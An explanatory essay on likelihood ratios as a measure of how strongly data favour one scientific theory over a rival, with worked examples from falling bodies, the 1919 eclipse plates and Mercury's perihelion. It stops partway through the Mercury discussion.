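# Likelihood ratios as a measure of how strongly experimental data favour one scientific theory over a rival

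## What a scientific theory says about a measurement

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an experimental result under one theory divided by its probability under a rival theory. If the first theory gives the result a probability of 60% and the second gives it 20%, the ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of the first. Physicists, astronomers and doctors use these ratios to express how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, and Cousins (2020), in *What is the likelihood function, and how is it used*, calls likelihood functions "ubiquitous" in data analysis at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Most of the work, and most of the room for error, is in finding the two probabilities, because many physical theories contain no probabilities as textbooks state them. Galileo's law of falling bodies, for example, gives a single time for a fall from a given height.

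### From a prediction to a spread of readings

A theory of falling bodies predicts a single time for a given drop, but the time an experimenter measures also depends on the air, the watch and the thumb that presses the button, and it varies a little from one drop to the next. To compare the theory with a reading, we must add a description of the measurement, because the theory gives probabilities for readings only in combination with that description.

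Cousins calls the combined description a statistical model. Its quantities include constants of nature and numbers that describe how the detector responds, such as the factors that convert flashes of light in lead tungstate crystals into the energies of the electrons that struck them. Even when all these numbers are fixed, the observations vary, either because conditions shift slightly or because the laws of quantum mechanics are random, so the model can give only a probability for each possible reading. Auxiliary assumptions are the claims about instruments, calculations or circumstances needed to get a prediction from a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of medical tests, where a white cell count is evidence for or against a disorder only when combined with a claim about how that disorder affects white cells.

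*Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, an article on the mathematical explanation website Arbital, describes an invented experiment in which Galileo and Aristotle drop a bowling ball from a 45-metre tower and time its fall with a watch that shows only whole seconds. Galileo's theory is that a falling object's speed increases by 9.8 metres per second every second. After 3 seconds the ball would be moving at 29.4 metres per second, its average speed would have been 14.7 metres per second, and it would have fallen 44.1 metres. It should therefore land just after the 3-second mark, and the watch should show 3.

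Galileo puts 90% of his probability on a reading of 3 and spreads the rest over other readings. Aristotle holds the watch, and his delay in reacting to the ball's release may not cancel his delay in reacting to its landing. Air resistance may matter more than Galileo supposes, so he puts 5% on a reading of 4. The watch may run slow, so he puts 4% on a reading of 2. About 1% covers everything else, including a broken watch. Aristotle's theory is only that heavy things seek the centre of the Earth. He thinks it fits any time between 0 and 5 seconds about equally well, so he puts 20% on each of five readings.

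| Reading | Galileo's theory | Vague theory | Ratio, Galileo to vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4% | 20% | 1 to 5 |
| 3 seconds | 90% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 4 seconds | 5% | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| Anything else | 1% | 40% | 1 to 40 |

The ball falls and the watch shows 3. That reading had a probability of 90% under Galileo's theory and 20% under the vague theory, so it favours Galileo's theory by 4.5 to 1. A reading of 4 would have favoured the vague theory by 4 to 1.

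Each theory's column must add up to 100%, because the possible readings exclude one another and together cover everything that can happen. As Cowan, a particle physicist, puts it in *Statistics Lecture 1*, "x must be somewhere". The same requirement is among the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms of probability, which Cowan (2019) lists for physicists in *Probability*. The essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* compares probability to a fixed lump of clay that must be distributed over the possible outcomes, so putting more on one outcome leaves less for the others.

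This is why a theory that can accommodate any result gains so little support from being right. Arbital's second pair of characters, Thag and Grek, argue about what a rock will do when Thag lets go of it. Thag's theory is that rocks do what they want, which explains a rise, a fall and anything else equally well, so each gets a probability of one third. Grek gives a fall 95% and splits the remaining 5% equally between the other two. When the rock falls, the likelihood ratio is about 3 to 1 in Grek's favour. If it had risen, the ratio would have been about 13 to 1 against her. Thag then tries to claim 100% for a rise and 100% for a fall, and Grek points out that his probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

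The 20% deserves more suspicion than the 90% because it comes from Aristotle's remark that any time up to 5 seconds would suit him, not from his physics. If he had said 10 seconds, with ten equally probable readings, each would have had 10% and the same drop would have favoured Galileo by 9 to 1. Arbital's remedy is for people to state their probabilities before the experiment. This matters more for a theory whose supporters decide case by case what it implies than for one like Newton's, where anyone who does the calculation gets the same prediction.

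### Likelihood is not the probability that a theory is true

The likelihood of a theory is the probability, or probability density, of the observed result under that theory. If the watch stops at 3, the likelihood is 0.90 for Galileo's theory and 0.20 for the vague theory, and the other probabilities in the table do not affect the ratio.

Those two numbers add up to 1.10. Had the watch shown 4, the two likelihoods would have been 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to 0.25. The first total shows that likelihoods are not probabilities of theories, because the probabilities of two mutually exclusive theories cannot add up to more than one. Each column of the table sums to one because it lists the probabilities of all the readings under one theory, but a row lists the likelihoods of the theories for one reading and need not sum to one. *Practical Statistics for the LHC* (2015) likewise warns that, for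 theories with a continuous parameter, the likelihood function need not integrate to one and should not be read as a probability density for the parameter.

"Likelihood" and "probability" are easy to confuse because they are near-synonyms in everyday English, and the British statistician Ronald Fisher, who separated them, had once confused them himself. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, traces how Fisher came to the distinction. In his first paper, written in 1912 while he was an undergraduate, Fisher described the parameter values that make the observed data most probable as the "most probable set of values". Ten years later he took this back: "I perceive that the word probability is wrongly used in such a connection". He argued that all we know is that one value of the parameter would yield the observed result (say) three times as frequently as another value would. He proposed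 to express this by saying that the first value has three times the likelihood of the second, which is a statement of a likelihood ratio.

Most people meet this mistake in medical tests. Suppose that a disorder affects one person in 1,000, and that a test comes out positive for 99% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disorder and 99 of them test positive, but so do 4,995 of the 99,900 people without it. Only about 2% of those who test positive have the disorder, though a patient with a positive result may well conclude that the chance is 99%. The 99% is the likelihood of the hypothesis "this patient has the disorder", and the 2% is its probability. They differ so much because the disorder is rare, which the likelihood does not take into account.

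Odds are another way of writing probabilities. The odds on one theory against another are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. If two theories are the only candidates and one has a probability of 80%, the odds on it are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 4.5 to 1 is a ratio of probabilities of the *reading*, although it is written like odds. By itself it does not make Galileo's theory 4.5 times as probable as Aristotle's. Arbital's Aristotle is a little loose when he says, after the drop, that he believes the theory about four and a half times as much as before. The result multiplies the odds on the theory by 4.5, not its probability, which could not rise from 50% to 225%.

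### The bell curve, sigma and the p-value

Real instruments seldom report whole seconds. As the watch shows finer fractions, the probability of any exact reading shrinks towards zero, whichever theory is true. Probability density avoids this problem. It is the probability per unit of the measured quantity, here per second. The area under the density curve between two times is the probability of a reading between them, and the total area is one. Unlike a probability, the density at a point can be greater than one.

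For measuring errors that build up from many small independent causes, the usual density is the bell curve, or normal distribution:

f(x) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) · exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here x is the reading and μ (mu) is the centre of the curve, which is the theory's prediction if the instrument has no bias. The standard deviation, σ (sigma), sets the curve's width. About 68.3% of readings fall within one sigma of the centre, 95.4% within two and 99.7% within three. Physicists also express disagreement in sigma, so a measurement that differs from a prediction by three times its uncertainty has a discrepancy of three sigma.

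One can use this curve to check Galileo's 90%, which turns out to be too high. Without air resistance the ball lands after 3.03 seconds, only 0.03 seconds after the watch changes from 2 to 3. Suppose that the timing errors follow a bell curve with a sigma of 0.1 seconds. The area below 3 seconds is then 38%, and the area between 3 and 4 is 62%. A reading of 3 now favours Galileo by about 3 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1. A reading of 2, which counted 5 to 1 against him in the table, would count almost 2 to 1 in his favour. The two calculations use the same law of falling bodies and differ only in the assumption about the timing error. Cousins points out that a likelihood is only as valid as the statistical model behind it, and that physicists at the collider therefore put great effort into calibrating their detectors and aligning their parts. Their models can have hundreds or even thousands of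 parameters.

With a finer watch, the likelihood ratio can be calculated from probability densities. Suppose the watch reads 3.10 seconds. With the same sigma, Galileo's theory gives that reading a density of about 3.1 per second. The vague theory spreads its probability evenly over 5 seconds, so it gives the reading a density of 0.2 per second. The likelihood ratio is 3.1 divided by 0.2, or between 15 and 16 to 1. The units cancel, so it does not matter that neither theory gave the exact reading any appreciable probability.

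Older papers often state uncertainty as a "probable error" instead of sigma. Half of the readings fall within this distance of the centre, and for a bell curve it equals 0.6745 sigma. A timing error with a sigma of 0.1 seconds therefore has a probable error of about 0.067 seconds. Readers of early twentieth-century results can mistake a discrepancy of three probable errors for one of three sigma, when it is only about two sigma.

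A number of sigmas can also be converted into a p-value, which is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from its prediction as the one observed. If the watch in the original table had shown 4, the likelihood of Galileo's theory would be 5%, but its p-value would be 10%, because the p-value also includes a reading of 2, which is just as far from 3, and the remaining 1%, which lies further away. Calculating a p-value doesn't require a rival hypothesis. Particle physicists customarily call a five-sigma result a discovery, and Cowan and Lista (2025), in *Statistics*, equate five sigma with a p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million. That figure counts deviations in only one direction, as is usual when only an excess would look like a new particle. Cowan and Lista add that the p-value "is not the probability of the hypothesis", so a five-sigma result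 does not mean that the older theory has a one in 3.5 million chance of being true.

### Simple and composite hypotheses

Many theories do not supply a definite probability for each reading, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson distinguished simple from composite hypotheses in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, a distinction still in use. A simple hypothesis fixes the probability of every possible result. A composite hypothesis has at least one adjustable parameter, and it fixes those probabilities only once every such parameter has a value.

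The theory "Falling objects gain 9.8 metres per second every second, and the timing error has a sigma of 0.1 seconds" is simple. "Falling objects gain speed at some constant rate" is composite, even with the same timing error, because it has no single likelihood until the rate is specified. At a rate of 9.8 the ball lands after 3.03 seconds, but at a rate of 5 it would land after 4.24 seconds and the watch would most probably show 4. The adjustable parameter may also belong to the apparatus. Neyman and Pearson's example is a bell curve whose centre is known and whose sigma may have any value. Galileo would be in that position if he trusted his law but had never measured the timing error of Aristotle's thumb.

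A vague hypothesis need not be composite. Aristotle's theory is as vague as possible, but once he assigns a probability of 20% to each of five readings, it is a simple hypothesis, and its likelihood is as definite as that of Galileo's theory.

How do we calculate the likelihood ratio from a measured value and its uncertainty? How much should the ratio change our belief in either theory? What remains undecided, however large the ratio is?

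## Calculating the ratio from a discrepancy and its uncertainty

If two theories each predict a definite value, and the measurement error follows a bell curve, the likelihood ratio depends only on how many sigmas each prediction lies from the measured value. We square those two numbers, take half the difference between the squares, and raise e (about 2.718) to that power.

### Dividing one bell curve by another

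Suppose the watch at the foot of the tower reads 3.10 seconds, again with a sigma of 0.1 seconds, but Galileo now faces a rival who also predicts a specific landing time. The rival holds that falling objects gain 8 metres per second of speed every second, not 9.8, so the ball should land after 3.35 seconds instead of 3.03.

Call the reading x, Galileo's prediction a and the rival's prediction b. The likelihood of Galileo's theory, A, is the height at x of a bell curve with its centre at a:

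f(x | A) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) · exp(−(x − a)² / (2σ²))

Here exp(y) means e to the power y. The likelihood of the rival theory, B, has the same form, with b in place of a. The factor in front contains only σ, which describes the watch and not the theories, so it cancels when we divide one likelihood by the other. Dividing exp(−u) by exp(−v) gives exp(v − u), which leaves

likelihood ratio, A over B = exp{ [(x − b)² − (x − a)²] / (2σ²) }

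The likelihood ratio of theory A to theory B is exp[(z_B² − z_A²) / 2], where z_A and z_B are the two discrepancies in sigmas. The reading of 3.10 seconds is 0.70 sigma from Galileo's prediction and 2.54 sigma from the rival's. The squares are 0.49 and 6.45, half their difference is 2.98, and the ratio is exp(2.98), or about 20 to 1 in Galileo's favour.

The units cancel in the exponent, so the ratio would be the same in minutes. The watch's resolution also cancels. A reading on a watch that shows hundredths of a second represents an interval 0.01 seconds wide, and its probability under either theory is roughly the density times that width, so the width cancels when we take the ratio. This works only if the density hardly changes across the interval. For the watch that showed whole seconds, the interval was ten times as wide as sigma, so we had to compare areas under the curve.

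The ratio grows very fast because the discrepancy is squared and then put in an exponent. The table shows the ratio when theory A predicts the measured value exactly.

| Discrepancy of theory B | Ratio in favour of theory A |
|---|---|
| 1 sigma | 1.6 to 1 |
| 2 sigma | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 sigma | 90 to 1 |
| 4 sigma | 3,000 to 1 |
| 5 sigma | 270,000 to 1 |
| 6 sigma | 66 million to 1 |

A three-sigma discrepancy therefore gives a ratio of at most 90 to 1 against theory B, reached only if the rival predicts the result exactly. If the rival is itself two sigma off, the ratio is 12 to 1 against theory B. If the rival is four sigma off, the ratio is 33 to 1 in favour of theory B. The p-value for theory B would be the same in all three cases.

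Multiplying out the squares gives a form that is often handier:

likelihood ratio, A over B = exp[ (a − b)(x − m) / σ² ], where m is halfway between a and b

A reading midway between the two predictions favours neither theory. As the reading moves from there towards one prediction, the ratio in that theory's favour grows by the same factor with each equal step, even after the reading passes the prediction. If the watch had read 3.00 seconds instead of 3.10, the ratio would have risen from 20 to about 500. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) uses this form with one of the two predictions set to zero.

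The formula is also very sensitive to sigma. Halving sigma while keeping the same reading quadruples the exponent, so Galileo's 20 to 1 becomes roughly 150,000 to 1. An experimenter who understates the error by half would therefore overstate the evidence here by a factor of several thousand. The larger ratios also depend on the far tails of the bell curve, where real instruments tend to produce more errors than the curve predicts.

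### Several measurements at once

When the errors of several measurements are independent, their densities multiply and so the exponents add. The sum of a theory's squared discrepancies, each in units of its own sigma, is its chi-squared:

χ²_A = (x₁ − a₁)²/σ₁² + (x₂ − a₂)²/σ₂² + …

The likelihood ratio is then exp[(χ²_B − χ²_A) / 2]. Physicists routinely publish chi-squared values, so a reader can often work out the ratio without the data. For example, a difference of 10 in chi-squared gives a ratio of about 148 to 1. The formula applies to theories with fixed predictions. If someone has adjusted a theory's parameters to lower its chi-squared, the calculation overstates the support for that theory.

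Errors are often not independent. If Galileo times two drops with the same watch and the watch runs slow, both readings are wrong in the same direction. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The chi-squared for two measurements becomes

χ² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose that theory A predicts both readings exactly and theory B predicts both two sigma too high. If the errors are independent, B has a chi-squared of 8 and the ratio is 55 to 1 in favour of A. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, B's chi-squared is 5.3 and the ratio falls to 14 to 1, because one slow watch could explain much of both discrepancies. As the correlation approaches 1, the ratio approaches 7.4 to 1, the value for a single measurement.

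Correlation can also strengthen the evidence. If theory B is two sigma too low for one drop and two sigma too high for the other, a correlation of 0.5 raises its chi-squared to 16 and the ratio to about 3,000 to 1. A slow watch shifts both readings in the same direction, so it can't explain discrepancies in opposite directions.

For more than two measurements, physicists collect the variances (the squares of the sigmas) and the correlations in a covariance matrix, V. Chi-squared is then (x − a)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − a), where x and a are the lists of readings and predictions. The ratio is still the exponential of half the difference in chi-squared, as long as V is the same under both theories.

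### When a prediction has its own uncertainty

A theory's prediction may also be uncertain, perhaps because the calculation is approximate or uses a poorly measured constant. If that uncertainty also follows a bell curve and is independent of the measuring error, the two variances add. Suppose the rival's prediction of 3.35 seconds has a sigma of 0.1 seconds. His theory then gives the reading a bell curve with a sigma of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141 seconds. This wider curve is a simple case of a marginal likelihood, because it averages over the values the prediction might take.

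The two curves now have different widths, so the factors in front no longer cancel:

likelihood ratio, A over B = (σ_B / σ_A) · exp[(z_B² − z_A²) / 2]

The reading of 3.10 seconds is now only 1.80 sigma from the rival's prediction. The exponential part is 3.9 and the factor in front is 1.41, so the ratio is 5.6 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. The rival's vagueness helps him here because the reading fell far from his prediction. If the watch had shown 3.35 seconds, the wider curve would have lowered his likelihood by a factor of 1.41, since a curve that covers more ground must be lower at its centre. Leaving out the factor in front ignores this reduction. If an uncertainty widens both curves by the same amount, as a poorly measured tower very nearly would, the two sigmas stay equal and the factor stays at one.

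### Counting events

Many experiments count things instead of measuring a quantity on a scale. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, the probability of seeing n of them when a theory predicts an average of a is

P(n | A) = aⁿ e^(−a) / n!

This is the Poisson distribution. When we divide by the same expression for a theory that predicts an average of b, the n! cancels:

likelihood ratio, A over B = (a/b)ⁿ · exp(b − a)

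Suppose that a detector records 10 events, where one theory predicts 9 and the other predicts 3. The probability of recording exactly 10 is 11.9% under the first theory and 0.08% under the second. The ratio of these probabilities is 3¹⁰ × e⁻⁶, or about 146 to 1 in favour of the first theory. Each further event would multiply the ratio by 3. Five events would favour the theory that predicts 3, by 1.7 to 1, and six would favour the theory that predicts 9, by 1.8 to 1. Recording no events would favour the theory that predicts 3 by about 400 to 1.

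Using the bell curve here, with a sigma equal to the square root of the expected count, gives a ratio of about 1,900 to 1, which is too high by a factor of 13. A Poisson distribution with an average of 3 has a longer upper tail than the bell curve, so 10 events are more likely than the bell curve implies. The two calculations agree better when the expected counts are large and the discrepancies are small.

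### What a planned experiment can deliver

The formula can show whether an experiment is worth doing before anyone takes a reading. Let d be the distance between the two predictions in sigmas. If theory A is true, the readings average a. Putting x = a into the formula gives an exponent of (a − b)² / (2σ²), or d²/2, which is the expected natural logarithm of the ratio. If theory B is true, the expected logarithm is −d²/2.

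If the two theories' predictions are three sigma apart, d²/2 is 4.5 and the typical ratio is e^4.5, or about 90 to 1 in favour of the true theory. A typical ratio of 1,000 to 1 requires a separation of 3.7 sigma, and a million to 1 requires 5.3. Averaging n independent readings divides sigma by √n, so the expected logarithm of the ratio grows in proportion to n.

Individual experiments can give ratios far from the typical value. The logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of d. At three sigma, about two-thirds of experiments will give a ratio between 4.5 to 1 and 1,800 to 1, and about one in fifteen will favour the wrong theory.

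The ratio will rarely favour the wrong theory strongly. Chugg and colleagues show that if the theory in the denominator is true, the ratio's average over all possible readings is 1. To take that average, we weight each ratio f(x | A) / f(x | B) by f(x | B), which leaves f(x | A), and the area under that curve is 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can't often be large, so the chance that the ratio reaches k in favour of the false theory is at most 1 in k. With bell curves, the chance is usually much smaller. At a separation of three sigma, the chance that the ratio favours the false theory by 90 to 1 or more is about 1 in 740.

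In counting experiments, the expected strength of the evidence depends on which theory is true. If the two theories predict 9 and 3 events, the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio corresponds to 49 to 1 in favour of the higher prediction when it is true, but only 15 to 1 in favour of the lower prediction when that is true.

### The eclipse of 1919

On 29 May 1919 two British expeditions photographed a total eclipse to find out whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, distinguished three possibilities. Gravity might not affect light. It might act on light as it acts on ordinary matter under Newton's law, which would shift a star seen at the edge of the Sun outwards by 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Or Einstein's general theory of relativity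 might be right, which would make the shift 1.75 arcseconds.

Einstein himself had calculated the smaller value in 1911, before he finished the theory. Eddington and Dyson called it "Newtonian", and Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* defends the label by noting that the German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar value in 1804 using only Newtonian physics. Neither prediction had an adjustable parameter, so once we know the measuring error, both hypotheses are simple.

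During totality the astronomers photographed the stars around the Sun and compared the plates with night-time photographs of the same stars. The main difficulty was that a slight change in a telescope's focus enlarges the whole picture, which moves stars outwards, as gravity also does. Enlargement moves the outermost stars most, while gravity moves those nearest the Sun most, so astronomers can separate the two effects if a plate shows enough sharp stars.

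Dyson and colleagues accepted results from two telescopes. One, with a 4-inch lens, stood at Sobral in northern Brazil and gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds with a probable error of 0.12. The other, on Principe, an island off West Africa, gave 1.61 with a probable error of 0.30. Eddington observed through cloud there and got only two usable plates, with five stars on each. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, multiply the probable errors by 1.48 to get sigmas of 0.18 and 0.45. The formula gives the ratios in the last column.

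| Telescope | Deflection (arcseconds) | Distance from 1.75 | Distance from 0.87 | Ratio, Einstein to Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.28 sigma | 6.17 sigma | 80 million to 1 |
| Principe | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.31 sigma | 1.64 sigma | 3.7 to 1 |

For the 4-inch telescope, the squares are 1.6 and 38.0, half their difference is 18.2, and e^18.2 is about 80 million. The errors of the two telescopes were independent, so we can multiply their ratios, which gives about 295 million to 1.

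The first digit of that number means very little. The probable error of 0.12 corresponds to a sigma of 0.178, which Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody round to 0.18. Without the rounding, the 4-inch ratio is 123 million to 1 instead of 80 million. Mistaking the probable error for a sigma would give 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1. About half of the variance for a sigma of 0.18 is an allowance for systematic error, which shifts every plate in the same direction. The scatter among the seven plates alone would give a sigma of 0.13.

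The two Principe plates could not have settled the question. The predictions are 0.88 arcseconds apart, or about two sigma for these plates, so the typical ratio to expect was 7 to 1, which is weak evidence. But the plates are strong evidence against the possibility that gravity does not bend light. A deflection of zero lies 3.6 sigma from Eddington's result, and the ratio in favour of Einstein's prediction over zero is about 570 to 1.

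For the 4-inch telescope the predictions are 4.9 sigma apart, which gives a typical ratio of about 155,000 to 1. The actual ratio was some 500 times larger because the result overshot Einstein's prediction. The philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour, who re-examined the eclipse in 1980, complained that 1.98 was too high to confirm his theory unequivocally. But it was 1.28 sigma too high, which is not unusual. The overshoot also worsens the fit to Newton's prediction far more than the fit to Einstein's, and the ratio depends only on the difference between the two fits.

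### The plates that Dyson set aside

The Sobral party had also brought an astrographic telescope, which photographs a wide area of sky. Its 16 measurable plates gave a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds, almost the Newtonian value. Dyson and colleagues reported this result but attached little weight to it and gave no final error for it. Earman and Glymour argued that it was hard to find decisive grounds for dismissing these plates while keeping those from Principe. Later writers turned this into a story about Eddington discarding data he disliked.

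What the decision did to the likelihood ratio depends almost entirely on the sigma we attach to the 0.93.

| Sigma for the astrographic result | Ratio from these plates alone | Ratio from all three telescopes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 12 billion to 1 for Newton | 40 to 1 for Newton |
| 0.48 | 4.3 to 1 for Newton | 69 million to 1 for Einstein |
| 0.9 | 1.5 to 1 for Newton | 200 million to 1 for Einstein |
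| Plates set aside | none | 295 million to 1 for Einstein |

Earman and Glymour used 0.48 as the uncertainty. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody object that this is the scatter of the individual plates around their average, not the uncertainty of the average, and that it leaves out systematic error. Their own fit to the five brightest stars has a scatter of 0.9, which they use as a rough error, though they warn that no reliable one exists. The measurements also do not follow a bell curve, because the last four plates disagree with the earlier ones. With either figure the astrographic plates have little effect on the ratio, and Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody conclude that including them does not change the result.

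The three telescopes together favour Einstein only if the astrographic sigma is above about 0.13, and it could be smaller. If the errors on the 16 plates were independent, averaging would reduce the scatter of 0.48 by a factor of four, to the 0.12 in the first row, and the rejected plates would outweigh both of the other telescopes. Eddington thought the random error was about this small. *Not Only Because of Theory* (Kennefick, 2007) quotes a letter of October 1919 in which he told Dyson that the probable errors of both Sobral results were below 0.1 arcseconds, so that the two were "manifestly discordant". The case for setting the plates aside therefore has to rest on evidence of a large systematic error.

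That evidence was good, and some of it came before anyone had measured a deflection. The telescope was in focus two nights before the eclipse, out of focus during it, and back in focus in July without any adjustment. The observers thought the Sun had heated the mirror that fed light into the telescope, causing the change in focus. Dyson and colleagues print a note written at 3 a.m. on 30 May, after the first four plates had dried: "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates."

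The astronomers could not tell whether the heat had enlarged the image or only blurred it, and the deflection they calculated depended on which had happened. If the image was enlarged as much as the plates seemed to show, the deflection was 0.93 arcseconds. If the scale had changed only by the small amount that the atmosphere and the Earth's motion would cause, the same measurements gave 1.52. With a sigma of 0.48, a deflection of 1.52 favours Einstein by 2.2 to 1. Changing this one doubtful assumption moved the result by 0.59 arcseconds, about five times the random error, and changed which theory it favoured.

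Dyson, not Eddington, made the decision in consultation with Davidson, who had operated the telescope. Davidson had distrusted the telescope before the analysis began, according to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019). Dyson had doubted Einstein's theory and wrote afterwards that the result was "contrary to my expectations".

Kennefick also found that Dyson's first draft averaged the two Sobral results to get 1.83 arcseconds. Eddington objected, partly because the average was suspiciously close to the value he believed in. Leaving out the astrographic plates therefore moved the published deflection away from Einstein's prediction. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody get 1.93 arcseconds without the plates and 1.82 with them, if the sigma is 0.48. Including the plates improves the agreement with Einstein but lowers the ratio in his favour from 295 million to 69 million,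 because it also brings the average closer to Newton's value.

The critics' objection to the Principe data is stronger. The American astronomer W. W. Campbell remarked in 1923 that Eddington's few images were poorer than those on the rejected plates, and that the logic of weighting them more heavily did "not seem entirely clear". Eddington answered that he had an independent measure of the scale, from photographs of another group of stars, and that the temperature on the island had hardly changed. Leaving out Principe changes the likelihood ratio by only a factor of 3.7, and the data from the 4-inch telescope still give 80 million to 1.

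In the late 1970s the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the surviving Sobral plates with a modern machine. Geoffrey Harvey published the results in 1979, and Kennefick reproduces them. The 4-inch plates gave 1.90 ± 0.11 arcseconds, close to the old value. The astrographic plates gave 1.55 ± 0.34, which favours Einstein over Newton by about 6 to 1. Andrew Murray, who wrote the software, told Kennefick that the problem in 1919 was less with the images than with the method. Dyson's team had measured the astrographic plates in only one direction, and so lost much of the information about their scale, while the modern machine measured them in both.

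The new value is almost the same as the 1.52 that Dyson's team obtained by assuming no real change of scale. The agreement suggests the assumption was right, though nobody could have shown this in 1919.

Harvey's combined result, 1.87 ± 0.13 arcseconds, gives a ratio of about 5 trillion to 1. Multiplying the ratios from his two separate results gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ to 1, because the errors he states for them would combine to a sigma of 0.105, not 0.13. Changing the assumed error by 0.025 arcseconds therefore changes the ratio by a factor of nearly six million. We should not multiply either figure by the ratios from 1919, because Harvey's team measured the same photographs.

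## Theories with adjustable parameters

A composite hypothesis, such as the claim that falling objects gain speed at some constant rate, has no single likelihood, because the probability density of a reading depends on the rate. Suppose the watch at the foot of the tower reads 3.10 seconds, again with a sigma of 0.1. The density of that reading is 2.4 per second if the rate is 10 metres per second every second, and 0.00003 per second if the rate is 7.

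When a hypothesis allows a range of rates, we usually get a single likelihood for it in one of two ways. We can take the likelihood at the rate that best fits the data, or average the likelihood over all the rates the hypothesis allows. The two methods can favour opposite theories on the same data.

### The best fit and the average

A rate of 9.37 predicts a landing time of exactly 3.10 seconds, which gives the reading a density of 3.99. Galileo's rate of 9.8 gives it 3.13. The maximised likelihood ratio is therefore 1.3 to 1 against Galileo. However accurate his prediction, a maximised ratio can never favour him, because his rate is one of those the composite hypothesis allows, and the best-fitting one must fit at least as well as his.

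*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) uses measurements that Galileo made in 1608 to show what can happen when theories are compared by their best fit. Galileo released a ball from seven heights on a slope and recorded how far it flew after leaving the slope. A quadratic law fits the seven distances well but not perfectly. A sixth-degree polynomial has seven adjustable coefficients, so it can pass through all seven points exactly. It therefore fits the data better than the quadratic law, although its predictions for greater heights are implausible.

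Statisticians can correct for this advantage by working out how large a maximised ratio to expect by chance. According to Wilks' theorem, if the simpler theory is true and there are plenty of data, twice the natural logarithm of the ratio follows a chi-squared distribution whose shape depends only on the number of extra parameters. Statisticians can use this result to convert the maximised ratio into a p-value. With two extra parameters, the p-value is 1 divided by the ratio. However, a p-value does not compare how probable the two theories made the data.

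Averaging does give such a comparison, at the cost of a further assumption. We must assign each rate a prior probability, meaning its probability before the reading. Suppose that the composite hypothesis allows the ten whole-number rates from 5 to 14 and makes them equally probable. Rates of 9 and 10 give the reading densities of 3.29 and 2.42. Rates of 8 and 11 give it 0.16 and 0.23, and the other six give it almost nothing. The average over all ten is 0.61. This is the marginal likelihood of the hypothesis. For a parameter θ that varies continuously, the average becomes an integral:

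marginal likelihood = ∫ f(x | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here f(x | θ) is the likelihood for a given value of the parameter and p(θ) is the prior density of that value.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. Galileo's theory has no adjustable parameters to average over, so its marginal likelihood is the likelihood calculated earlier, 3.13. The Bayes factor is 3.13 divided by 0.61, or 5.1 to 1 in favour of Galileo's theory, although the maximised likelihood ratio was 1.3 to 1 against it.

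The composite hypothesis has the lower average likelihood because it assigns most of its probability to rates that fit the data poorly. If it had allowed every whole-number rate from 1 to 20, the ten additional rates would have added nothing to the sum and the average likelihood would have halved, raising the Bayes factor to about 10.

The penalty doesn't depend simply on the number of parameters. A parameter that makes no difference to the predicted reading adds no penalty, because the likelihood is the same for all its values and so is the average. A hypothesis with no adjustable parameters can lose in the same way. Jefferys and Berger describe how compilers of mathematical tables used to catch plagiarists. In a table of 1,000 sines, about 100 entries could be rounded either up or down, and the compiler chose at random. If a competitor's table has the same pattern of rounding, that pattern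 had a probability of 1 if the competitor copied and 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ if the competitor worked independently. Independent work could have produced this pattern or any other, but the likelihood ratio favours copying by about 10³⁰ to 1.

### Mercury's orbit

The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun. Jefferys and Berger give the total advance, as seen from Earth, as 5,599 arcseconds per century. Of this, 5,025 come from the slow turning of the Earth's axis and 531 from the pull of the other planets, which leaves about 43. According to Will's *New General Relativistic Contribution to Mercury's Perihelion Advance* (2018), the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier pointed out this discrepancy in 1859.

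Einstein's general theory of relativity accounts for the remainder with a formula for the extra advance in each orbit:

advance = 6πGM / [a(1 − e²)c²]

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, and a and e describe the size and elongation of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers already knew all these quantities, so nothing in the formula was adjustable. With modern values, the formula gives about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, or 42.98 arcseconds per century.

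Jefferys and Berger take their measurement from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer at Columbia University who rejected relativity. Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 ± 1.4 arcseconds per century and Einstein's prediction as 42.9. Jefferys and Berger treat the 1.4 as a probable error, which makes sigma about 2.0.

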